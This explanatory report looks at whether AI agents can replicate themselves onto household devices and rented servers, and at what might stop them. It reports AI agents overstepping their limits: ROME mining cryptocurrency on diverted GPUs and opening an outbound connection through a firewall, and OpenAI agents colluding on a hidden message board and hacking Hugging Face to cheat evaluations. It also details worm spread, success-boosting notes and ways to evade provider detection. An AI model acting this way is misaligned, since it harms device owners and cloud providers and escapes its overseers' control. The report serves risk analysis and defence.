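The 15 TV boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total, and each had 4 GB of memory. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so no single box could hold it. But a language model is a series of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before, and different machines can hold different layers. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese press account of the study, each box held two layers and passed its results to the next box over a local network.

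The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. According to 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), each box has to wait for the one before it, which takes up most of the time. At this speed, the model could write about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent needed to write 20,000 tokens to set up one new copy, the writing alone would take 14 hours. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect this kind of replicator to be slow, taking days to double its number of copies.

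Running the model on boxes in different homes would be somewhat slower. Each token took about 2.6 seconds on the local network. If the internet added 50 milliseconds to every handover between boxes, each token would take about three quarters of a second longer.

Reliability could be a bigger problem, because the model stops if any box goes offline and no other box takes over its layers. If each box is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together 86% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to 46%. A replicator would need spare boxes and software to manage them.

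A device also needs memory for its normal job. Saxton tried to run a model with 4 billion parameters on a home computer that had 4 GB of memory and was already controlling the lights. The model needed about 3.6 GB, but only 3 GB was free. An intruder could free up memory by stopping the device's normal work, but the owner would then be more likely to notice a problem, such as a television box that no longer plays video.

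Zhou and Freeman also estimated how much computing power many such devices could provide. Their example, 量子位 reports, was Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second in total, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. At 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be only 52,000, so Zhou and Freeman must have assumed faster groups, perhaps because each group works on several texts at once.

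Either way, two million devices provide surprisingly little computing power. An agent with money could get the same output far more easily by renting 40 GPUs, which would cost $80 to $160 an hour at $2 to $4 each. The devices are attractive because they cost the agent nothing and no single owner can switch them all off.

### Nine types of hardware

The researchers themselves installed the model on the TV boxes. In a separate experiment, they asked Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to install a model. It got Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. These ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia circuit board, to Macs and a PC with a high-end gaming graphics card.

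爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) describes setting up a model on an unfamiliar device as the most underestimated part of replication. The agent has to choose an inference server that supports the machine, find compatible versions of the other software it needs, and fix errors that may be specific to that machine. An ordinary worm's author has to prepare for each type of device in advance, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

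Qwen installed Llama 3.1 rather than a copy of itself, but the two models are about the same size, so the same machines would probably have had enough memory for Qwen. Software might have been more of a problem, because inference servers have had longer to add support for Llama 3.1, which is older. The experiment also did not include finding a device or gaining access to it.

### Eight emulated devices

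The experiment that came closest to testing the whole process used eight cloud machines running an Android emulator, software that imitates an Android device. A firewall separated them from the rest of the internet. The researchers started a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that could do this. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for reaching all eight is about 38% to 96%. Smaller open models could do individual steps but failed to combine them.

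差评 counts 39 successes out of 40. If the eight machines include the one where the worm started, it had only 35 chances to spread to another machine and succeeded in 34. The success rate is about 97% either way.

The worm transferred its harness and the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but GLM-5.2 did not copy its own weights. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the emulated devices were too small for it. Ganglani's *GLM 5.2 (744B) MIT Open Model After Claude Ban* (2026) gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 372 GB, the entire memory of 93 of the $55 TV boxes.

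The worm left a working Llama model on each device, but GLM-5.2 still made the decisions. If someone had switched off the GLM-5.2 server, the worm would have stopped spreading unless Llama could make the decisions instead, and models of that size failed the test. Copies of Guan and colleagues' worm on machines without GPUs also depended on a model running elsewhere. The experiment shows that GLM-5.2 can direct the spread of another model through a network, but not that a model can sustain its own spread from the devices it has taken over.

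Llama 3.1 8B would also be a tight fit on real TV boxes. At 4 bits it takes up about 4 GB, which is all the memory one box has, so the worm would have to split it between at least two. Zhou and Freeman tested splitting a model separately from spreading one, but a replicator on TV boxes would have to do both.

### Notes that later copies inherit

The most important result for models with fixed weights is that notes from earlier attempts made later attempts more successful. Zhou and Freeman tested this with Qwen3.5-9B and a harness called Memento. When an agent got stuck while setting up a model, the harness started a new agent and gave it the previous agent's notes, including the errors that agent had encountered and the fixes it had tried. Over six generations, the success rate was 45% in the first and between 61% and 84% in the later ones.

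Qwen's weights were the same in the sixth generation as in the first, and only the text it started with had changed. A developer who publishes an open-weight model therefore can't assume that its success rate at release is the highest it will reach. Evaluators who test only fresh agents could measure 45% and miss what the model can do with a few generations of notes.

The improvement could determine whether a population of copies grows. Suppose each copy would produce two more if every set-up worked. The reproduction number would be 0.9 at a 45% success rate, 1.2 at 61% and 1.7 at 84%. The population would shrink in the first case and grow in the other two.

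Retrying would also help, as it did for Guan and colleagues' worm, but an agent that succeeded 45% of the time would need an average of 2.2 attempts per success, compared with 1.2 at an 84% success rate. The extra attempts matter on hardware that takes hours to generate a few pages of text.

How much the notes would help outside the laboratory depends on what they contain. A note that records which software version works on one model of TV box is very useful on the next identical box but almost useless on a smart oven. A general lesson, such as checking free memory before downloading anything, would help on both. Notes can also be wrong, and copies would inherit the mistakes.

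Zhou and Freeman also tried giving Qwen a stronger adviser, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8. 量子位 reports that this did not help, because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions when it got badly stuck. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that access to a stronger model isn't enough to overcome a weak agent's limits. But the result may apply only to an adviser that just answers questions. One that read the error logs itself, or took over the task, might do much better. In the eight-device experiment, a strong model directed the work from a separate server and nearly always succeeded.

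### Was the experiment engineered to succeed?

The emulated devices had an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman say this makes their results an upper bound on real-world success. They call their tests "simplified evaluations" and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, thinks the study's limits undermine its message. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open.

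The open port matters a lot for household devices. Many are badly secured, as the size of Kimwolf suggests, but a worm on the internet would have to find the vulnerable ones among many that are not, and the experiment does not show how long that would take. The port matters much less for judging whether GLM-5.2 can install a model once it has access, and installation was the harder part of the test.

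The instruction to spread means that the experiment tests only capability, not propensity, like most of the earlier laboratory runs.

Kurtzer's strongest criticism is of the headline. The study's title refers to replication "without access to a datacenter", but the model that directed the spread ran on a separate server, and the emulated devices were cloud machines. The TV boxes were real, but the researchers themselves set up the model on them. However, the title says only that models "may be capable" of such replication, and the study's opening summary describes it as something small models could do in the future.

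The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The Dispute Index's overview of the argument, updated on 19 October, mentions no reply from Anthropic to Kurtzer. Zhou and Freeman disclosed the open port and the separate server in the study itself, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the results support the warning.

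### The forecast for the end of 2026

At the time of the study, GLM-5.2, the open model that could complete the process, was far too large for the devices, and the models that fit were not capable enough. Zhou and Freeman put the size limit at about 30 billion parameters for a model spread over a group of devices. They roughly estimate that models below this limit will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

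The rate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 爱范儿 reports that small models have gained 13.7 points a year on this index. At that rate, they would gain about 3 points between the study's publication and the end of the year, so the forecast implies that the trend for small models was only about 3 points below GLM-5.2 in mid-October.

The gap is so small that the date depends heavily on how well the index measures the skills needed for replication. Small models might have caught up on general benchmarks but still be worse at long tasks, where one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If they needed 5 more points to make up for this, the date would be more than four months later. It could also be earlier, because the true threshold may be lower than the score of GLM-5.2, the weakest model known to have passed.

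By early December 2026 the forecast had a few weeks left to run. A new small model with the same index score as GLM-5.2 would confirm the trend, but only a repeat of the eight-device test would show whether the model can do what GLM-5.2 did. A model can score well on the index and still fail at a particular task. In the test of self-copying programs described earlier, the newer Qwen3.8 27B failed, although Qwen3.6 27B succeeded.

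To replicate on household devices, even a small model that passed the test would still have to direct the whole process from the devices it ran on, at their speed and while some of them went offline. Zhou and Freeman say that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible "soon after" the end of the year. 爱范儿 takes the forecast to mean a year or two.

### What carries over to rented servers

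In experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the size limit, completed the process on a standard GPU server in a third of its runs, though the server was easy to break into and had a common type of GPU, for which most AI software is written. This suggests that unfamiliar hardware is a large part of what makes TV boxes difficult for small models.

An agent that rents a server avoids most of that difficulty. It can choose a machine with a familiar GPU and suitable software already installed, and the provider gives it a login, so the open port in Zhou and Freeman's test is irrelevant. The inherited notes would probably help less than they did on unfamiliar devices, because the agent has less to work out. But they would be easier to reuse, since a provider may have thousands of nearly identical machines. They could also cover other parts of the process, such as what size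 of server the model needs.

If a provider closes an agent's account, the agent may have to move to another provider with different GPUs to keep its copies running. A 9-billion-parameter model can set up an inference server on 8 of 9 types of hardware, so changing GPUs is unlikely to be the hardest part of moving. Opening another account and paying for it would probably be harder.

The size limit doesn't apply to rented servers either. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 could run on a server with five 80 GB GPUs and make copies of itself using its own weights, which it could not do on the emulated devices. Its 372 GB of files would take about 50 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. At $2 an hour for each GPU, the server would cost $240 a day, compared with $48 for the single GPU in the earlier examples. For an agent that rents servers, small models as capable as GLM-5.2 would mainly make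 each copy cheaper.

The study's warning that there would be "no centralized point to shut off" does not apply to rented servers, because a cloud provider can end all the servers on an account at once. Somebody trying to clear a worm from TV boxes would have to deal with many owners, some of whom don't know that their box is a computer. Zhou and Freeman's proposed defences are also mostly for household networks. According to 量子位, they include watching for devices that suddenly transfer several gigabytes, and stronger rules on default passwords, which Britain has already introduced. Even on a home network, a large download to a TV box could just be a film, though a large upload from one would be more suspicious.

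## What agents have done outside replication tests

In every laboratory experiment so far, researchers obtained the computers before the agent started. Outside the laboratory, at least one agent has reportedly rented a server itself. In February 2026 Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallets, announced that an agent had rented a server, paid for it in bitcoin and set up a second agent there. Alby (2026) calls this the first agent to pay for its own infrastructure and produce a "child".

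### A server for a child agent

Roland Bewick, a developer at Alby, ran the experiment with an agent on OpenClaw. According to the notes for *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, a podcast episode from March 2026, the agent rented a server, funded the child and bought credits for using AI models. It paid through Lightning, a network for quick, small bitcoin payments, so nobody had to enter a card number.

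Bewick probably put the bitcoin in the first agent's wallet, though Alby didn't identify the funder in its post. In *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw*, Alby's guide to its tools, a person connects a wallet to an agent and can give it a monthly budget. Neither Alby nor Bewick mentions the first agent earning anything in their public accounts. The agent could spend money, which is useful for replication, but someone else supplied that money.

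The agent almost certainly did not copy any model weights. Bewick uses it as a personal assistant, and it pays by use for models that run elsewhere, according to notes by the podcast host Jake. The child got credits for the same kind of service, so it needed no GPU, and the model companies could still cut off its access. The child may also not have been an exact copy of its parent. Bewick's agent creates new agents for jobs such as handling email or doing continuous research, so a child could have quite different instructions.

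It is also unclear how much the agent decided for itself. Alby describes the purchases as autonomous, but in one example in its guide the agent pays only after the user confirms. The March podcast notes describe agents as having "whatever autonomy you grant" them. Bewick may have approved each step, or given one instruction and let the agent do the rest.

All of this evidence comes from Bewick, who was interviewed on both podcasts, or from Bewick's employer. Alby also gains if people decide that agents should pay in bitcoin. Still, the basic claim is easy to believe, because the best model in AISI's 2025 tests already scored 84% on obtaining compute, and a small server is among the simplest things to rent. More importantly, the evidence doesn't include how many times the agent tried, what it spent, or how long the child kept running.

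The host didn't ask for identity documents, so the case doesn't show whether an agent can pass an identity check. According to the March podcast notes, agents need services of this kind because they can't upload an ID or wait for a verification email. The email claim is too strong, since Runpod lets agents sign up with an emailed code.

### Mining cryptocurrency on the researchers' GPUs

Bewick's agent rented servers because he wanted it to, but agents have also acted in ways their developers did not intend. While researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training a model called ROME, it mined cryptocurrency without their intending it. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper published in December 2025, describes the incident.

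ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks many times and strengthens whatever led to success. It ran code in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments, on Alibaba Cloud servers. Early one morning, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from these servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

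The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. They then compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the agent itself had started the suspicious traffic, which consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

The agent diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside address, which the researchers call the most striking instance. This type of connection can let someone outside get past a firewall. None of the agent's tasks included instructions to do either of these things, and none required them.

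ROME's behavior is better evidence of propensity than most of the laboratory results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents made extra copies after their prompts gave them a service to protect, whereas ROME's prompts contained no comparable reason to mine cryptocurrency. ROME took computing power and opened a connection without being told to, but the researchers don't report that it tried to copy its weights or rent a server.

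It is unclear why ROME mined cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which suggests that mining was a means to something else, yet it did nothing for the tasks that earned ROME its rewards. The researchers' account of the incident includes no transcripts and doesn't identify who controlled the cryptocurrency wallet. ROME may somehow have learned to seek money, or it may have come across mining software in a coding task and run it without any larger purpose. These explanations have very different implications for replication.

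The account also gives no figure for how many GPUs the agent diverted or how much it earned. Mining on somebody else's GPU can be profitable even when the income is tiny. If mining earns 5 cents an hour on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, a miner who pays the rent loses $1.95 an hour, while a miner who diverts the GPU keeps the 5 cents and the owner loses $2 of computing. ROME's mining therefore isn't evidence that an agent could earn enough to pay rent.

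The two cases cover different steps, and neither gets as far as a model running on its own weights on a new machine:

| Step | Bewick's OpenClaw agent | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Money or credit | Spent bitcoin, probably Bewick's | Mined cryptocurrency, amount unknown |
| Account and identity | Met no identity check | Used the researchers' servers |
| Provisioning | Rented a server | Diverted GPUs that were already running |
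| Weights | Used a hosted model | No copying reported |
| Starting the model | Not needed | Not reported |
| Keeping it running | Time unknown | No copy to keep running |
| Repeating | No grandchild reported | Not reported |

The researchers responded by creating training examples about security. Some were ordinary coding tasks with a hidden temptation, such as a shortcut that involved changing protected system files. They paired these tasks with examples of an agent completing them safely, and used both in ROME's later training.

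### Using computers inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents went further than ROME in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. They had improvised it on a shared server for storing software, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI had supplied the models, the machines they started on and a set of hacking tasks, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers to cheat on those tasks. METR's findings concern access and coordination. METR didn't test whether an agent could rent a server or keep a copy of itself running on one.

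METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. It also judged that the agents might have had a reason to do so.

### Products that advertise self-funding agents

Outside the AI companies, people are selling agents that pay their own bills. Descendant's *A Manifesto for Digital Autonomy* offers an OpenClaw agent that pays for its server and its use of a language model each month from a bitcoin wallet. The customer pays a set-up fee and makes the first deposit in the wallet. How long the agent runs depends on the size of that deposit and whether the agent earns anything. If it shuts down, it sends what is left to its parent's wallet.

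Spawnling sells a similar agent, with its own cryptocurrency wallet, as a hosting subscription. On one plan the agent goes dormant after a month unless the customer pays again, and on the others it runs as long as the customer keeps paying.

An agent can pay its own bills for a long time without supporting itself. If its costs are greater than its income, it lasts for

months of running = starting balance / (monthly costs − monthly income)

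Take an agent with $60 in its wallet and costs of $20 a month:

| Monthly income | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| $0 | 3 months |
| $10 | 6 months |
| $19 | 5 years |
| $20 | Indefinitely |

The agent that earns $19 would look like a success for five years, although it never covers its costs. Any of these agents would look self-supporting if its owner kept topping up the wallet. To tell whether the agents support themselves, one would need to know how much each earned from people other than its owner, or how many were still running a year after their owners' last payment. These figures don't appear to be public for either product.

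There is a little anecdotal evidence about what agents earn. A set-up guide published as kai-familiar, written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, includes the agent's accounts for its first two days. The owner sent 10,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), and 9,646 arrived after fees. The agent earned nothing on the first day and 500 satoshis on the second, for vouching for another participant in a trust network.

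At an illustrative price of $100,000 per bitcoin, 500 satoshis are worth 50 cents. That is a quarter of the $2 a day that an agent working two hours a day might pay for a hosted model, not counting the cost of a server, and about 1% of the $48 a day for a rented GPU. The reward also came from taking part in a network of agents, not from a customer who needed work done. Payments like that seem unlikely to support many agents unless people keep putting money in.

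At a 2025 hackathon, a team built an agent called Rektbot 9000 whose goal was to survive. It traded bitcoin futures with borrowed money and would "die" permanently when its balance reached zero. The project description published by bitcoin++ says the agent would "probably not" make money and invites spectators to send it bitcoin to help it survive. Because the agent could receive donations, surviving for a long time wouldn't have shown that it could trade profitably. The description doesn't say how the experiment ended.

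### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an open-weight model renting machines and keeping copies of itself running on them without human help. *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) likewise said in mid-October that fully independent replication "remains unproven".

A convincing case of autonomous replication would need provider records showing who opened and paid for the account, evidence that the model's own weights were on the rented machine, and logs covering enough time to rule out a person stepping in to fix things. ROME's trainers had detailed logs but no copy to examine. Bewick's agent produced a child agent, but Alby's post about it includes no logs.

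Published successes are poor evidence of how often agents succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each tell an agent to rent a server and support itself, and ten of the agents manage it. If only the owners of those ten write about it, the public sees ten successes. It would also see ten if only 20 people had tried and half had succeeded, but the success rate would be 50% instead of 1%. Companies that sell wallets or hosting for agents have an obvious reason to publicise successes but none to count failures.

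Incidents that embarrass a company can instead be underreported, because the company may not notice them or may not publish them prominently. *Let It Flow*, the ROME paper, disclosed the mining in a part about training data. The paper appeared in December, and the Forbes article that *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites on the case is dated 11 March, more than two months later.

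OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In September, outside researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a small volunteer wiki. If agents can do this much at a company with its own security staff, a single copy on a rented server could easily escape attention, since it would look to the provider like any other customer running a language model.

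Even a known incident can be difficult to reconstruct. Redwood Research (2026), which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, focused mostly on one week and did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators couldn't query the model that did most of the damage, and they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts. A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* cites METR's estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of text processing. Few cloud companies would spend that much to investigate one suspicious customer. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help with agents inside AI companies, but it wouldn't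 cover an open-weight model that somebody had downloaded and released.

How reassuring the lack of confirmed cases is depends on how likely each one would be to come to light. If cases come to light independently, the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of cases and p is the chance that any one becomes public:

| Actual cases | None public if p = 10% | None public if p = 1% |
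|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | Less than 0.1% | 13% |

Nobody knows the value of p. If it is 10%, the absence of reports is strong evidence against 50 cases but very weak evidence against one. If it is 1%, even 50 cases could plausibly have gone unreported. A large, growing population would be harder to miss than these figures suggest, because each new copy needs another machine and another payment, and a mistake by one copy could expose the rest. A few copies that earn just enough to keep running, or that have a discreet sponsor, would be much harder to rule out.

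## Identity checks, shutdowns, laws and company safety rules

The host that rented a server to Bewick's agent didn't ask for identity documents. A provider that does ask can stop an agent before it rents anything, and it has several more chances later. An agent would meet the barriers in roughly this order:

| Barrier | What it checks or limits | Step it affects | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
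| Identity check | Who is responsible for the account | Account and identity | No published success rate against agents |
| Payment check | Whether the customer can pay | Money or credit | Runpod won't start a server without enough credit |
| Quota | How many machines the account can run | Provisioning, repeating | The provider's software enforces it, but no published test involves a replicating agent |
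| Spending limit | How fast the account can spend | Provisioning, repeating | The same as for quotas |
| Abuse detection | Whether the account's activity looks harmful | Keeping it running | Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged ROME's mining |
| Account closure | Ends every server on the account | Keeping it running | Works on that account once the provider acts |

An identity check establishes who is responsible for an account, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program is placing the orders. A developer who passes the check and then gives an agent an API key has done nothing wrong, and the provider's record of its customer is still accurate. The check therefore matters most when an agent needs a new account and has no person or company to open one for it.

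An imperfect identity check can still slow replication. Suppose each copy needs its own account and the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 1.2. Then 100 copies lead to 619 in the tenth generation. A check that stopped one new account in five would cut the reproduction number to 0.96, and the tenth generation would have about 66 copies. If all the copies share one account, the agent faces the check only once, but the provider can stop every copy by closing that account.

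Quotas and spending limits work even if nobody notices anything wrong. At $2 an hour for each GPU, Runpod's default limit of $80 an hour allows 40 copies of an AI that uses one GPU. However profitable those copies are, a 41st can't start on that account until a person raises the limit. GLM-5.2 needs about five GPUs, so the same limit would allow only eight copies.

Abuse detection requires more judgement. The firewall that caught ROME reacted to familiar signs of trouble, which a copy doing paid work on a rented GPU may never show. False alarms are also a problem when replicating agents are rare. Suppose ten of a provider's 100,000 customers are replicating agents, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine agents and about 1,000 ordinary customers. Closing all those accounts automatically would be hard to justify, so staff would have to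 review them while the copies kept running.

### The case for checking cloud customers

Banks already have to verify their customers, and some governments have considered requiring companies that rent out computers to do the same. In support, the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security notes that "know your customer" rules in other industries help firms identify risks such as fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism.

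The rules would stop some agents from opening accounts that they could use to replicate, and would give investigators a name when a copy did cause trouble. The second benefit could be larger. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was working out who or what was responsible. A verified customer record would help with that, even if the customer turned out to be a careless developer.

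Industry groups objected strongly when the Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the department had offered no substantial evidence that the rule would work. This criticism is fair. Experience in banking shows that companies can run identity checks on a large scale, but it does not show how many malicious cloud customers the checks would stop.

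ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) doubted that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts. The think tank also warned that the paperwork would divert security staff from finding attacks. But Volt Typhoon is a harder case than an unsponsored AI agent, which lacks a state's resources and has no legal identity of its own to present.

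Identity checks would also reduce privacy, because millions of honest customers would have to hand over personal information to catch a few bad ones. Every provider that stored this information would become a more attractive target for thieves. The checks would also cost small providers more per customer. If a checking system cost $200,000 a year to run, a provider with 100,000 customers would pay $2 for each, while one with 1,000 customers would pay $200. Small GPU companies might have to raise their prices or leave the market.

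Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports the argument that the rule would encourage honest AI developers to use providers outside the United States. If many customers did, American providers would lose business and American investigators could no longer see those customers' accounts. Some companies also said that they already had security measures and that adding more would impose undue cost.

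When a company buys cloud services in bulk and resells them, the original provider may not know who the end customers are. The proposal therefore covered foreign resellers too. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, it had consequences for a US provider that knew, or should have known, that a reseller had failed to fix problems. Covering resellers closes this gap, but it makes the provider partly responsible for checks it doesn't carry out.

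### Where the proposed rule stands

The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes that US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and run a formal identification programme. The government could also restrict particular foreign customers' access. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024 and is based on a January 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity in general.

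According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal would cover services that deliver web content or look up domain names, as well as rented servers. It also included audits, government approval of identification programmes, and civil and criminal penalties.

Even so, it would have missed many of the cases that matter for replication. It didn't require identity checks on American customers, so its main requirement wouldn't have covered an agent using an American developer's account. Its AI provisions would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A replicating agent wouldn't trigger such a report, because it runs a model that somebody else has already trained.

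The US Department of Commerce (2024) accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow, but none appears to have been issued by early December 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose summary is based on a copy from March 2025. The draft AI rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 concerned chip exports, not cloud customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

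Newer laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act mostly regulate the companies that develop advanced models. No US or EU law in force appears to require cloud companies to verify customers specifically to prevent AI misuse or replication.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and EU requirements, shows how these laws apply indirectly to replication. It covers "loss of control", which includes being unable to shut a model down reliably. The most serious of its three tiers gives the example of a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures" and outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. The first ability fits a self-replicating model well, but a model much weaker than the one in the example could still rent a server and copy itself. OpenAI also calls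 the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for those related to AI self-improvement.

### Who can switch off a copy

A cloud company can close an account and end all its servers without finding the agent's owner or understanding what the agent was doing. It owns the machines. It doesn't have that power over machines elsewhere:

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it directly |
|---|---|
| A rented server | The cloud company, or whoever controls the account |
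| A hacked computer | The computer's owner, after noticing the problem |
| A computer belonging to the person running the agent | That person, or the authorities if they have legal grounds to seize it |

If an agent breaks into a university's server, there is no account to close. The university can disconnect and wipe the machine, but a cloud company can't do anything. If a person runs the agent on a GPU at home, there may be no outside company that knows it exists. An internet provider could cut the connection, but the model would still run.

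An agent could also have copies in more than one of these places. Closing its cloud account would then remove the rented copies but leave the others, some of which might be able to rent more computers. Investigators would need to locate those copies to remove them, and the closed account's records might be their best lead.

### Plans for a rogue AI that has already spread

RAND, an American research organisation, published two studies of the problem in 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Open models make detection harder because people can use and modify them without oversight. The researchers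 recommend that governments share more information, including about who has computing resources.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a far more extreme case, in which copies of a rogue AI have spread around the world and threaten catastrophe, and the United States has to act quickly and alone. Vermeer examines three options and finds none of them reliable.

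One way to shut down computers over a large area is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many of the computers, while the power grid might be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack.

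Another option is to shut down the internet. The most practical target may be the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the copies of the AI, and people would then have to find and delete them without the internet.

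Such a shutdown would stop an agent that depends on a hosted model as soon as the agent lost its connection. An agent with its own weights could keep running on the local machine, but it couldn't earn money online or send its weights to another server.

The last option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could also lose control of these programs.

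Vermeer is pessimistic about stopping copies that have already spread all over the world. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that these would probably be better if the authorities could identify specific targets. A dozen copies on known cloud accounts would be such targets, so the study gives little reason to think they would be hard to stop.

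*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. If it is impossible, the only useful preparation is to limit what a rogue AI could attack. Both papers rely on scenarios, not on trials of an actual shutdown. Scenarios can reveal obstacles, but not how quickly providers in several countries would act together.

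### Anthropic's policy on replication

AI companies have also written rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will put in place when a model reaches them.

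Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could take various early steps towards replication would have required ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against theft and misuse. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, from October 2024, turned replication into a "checkpoint" that no longer required ASL-3. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

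*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized Anthropic at the time for not explaining the 2024 change. Another critical post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, noted that the earlier policy had aimed to contain models that might copy themselves out, as well as to prevent people from stealing them, while the new one dealt only with security.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, but neither decision about replication appears in it. In the log, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite that introduced reports on the risks of all its deployed models. When it announced that version, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework". GovAI thinks it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite as a whole,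 but it doesn't explain why replication should matter less.

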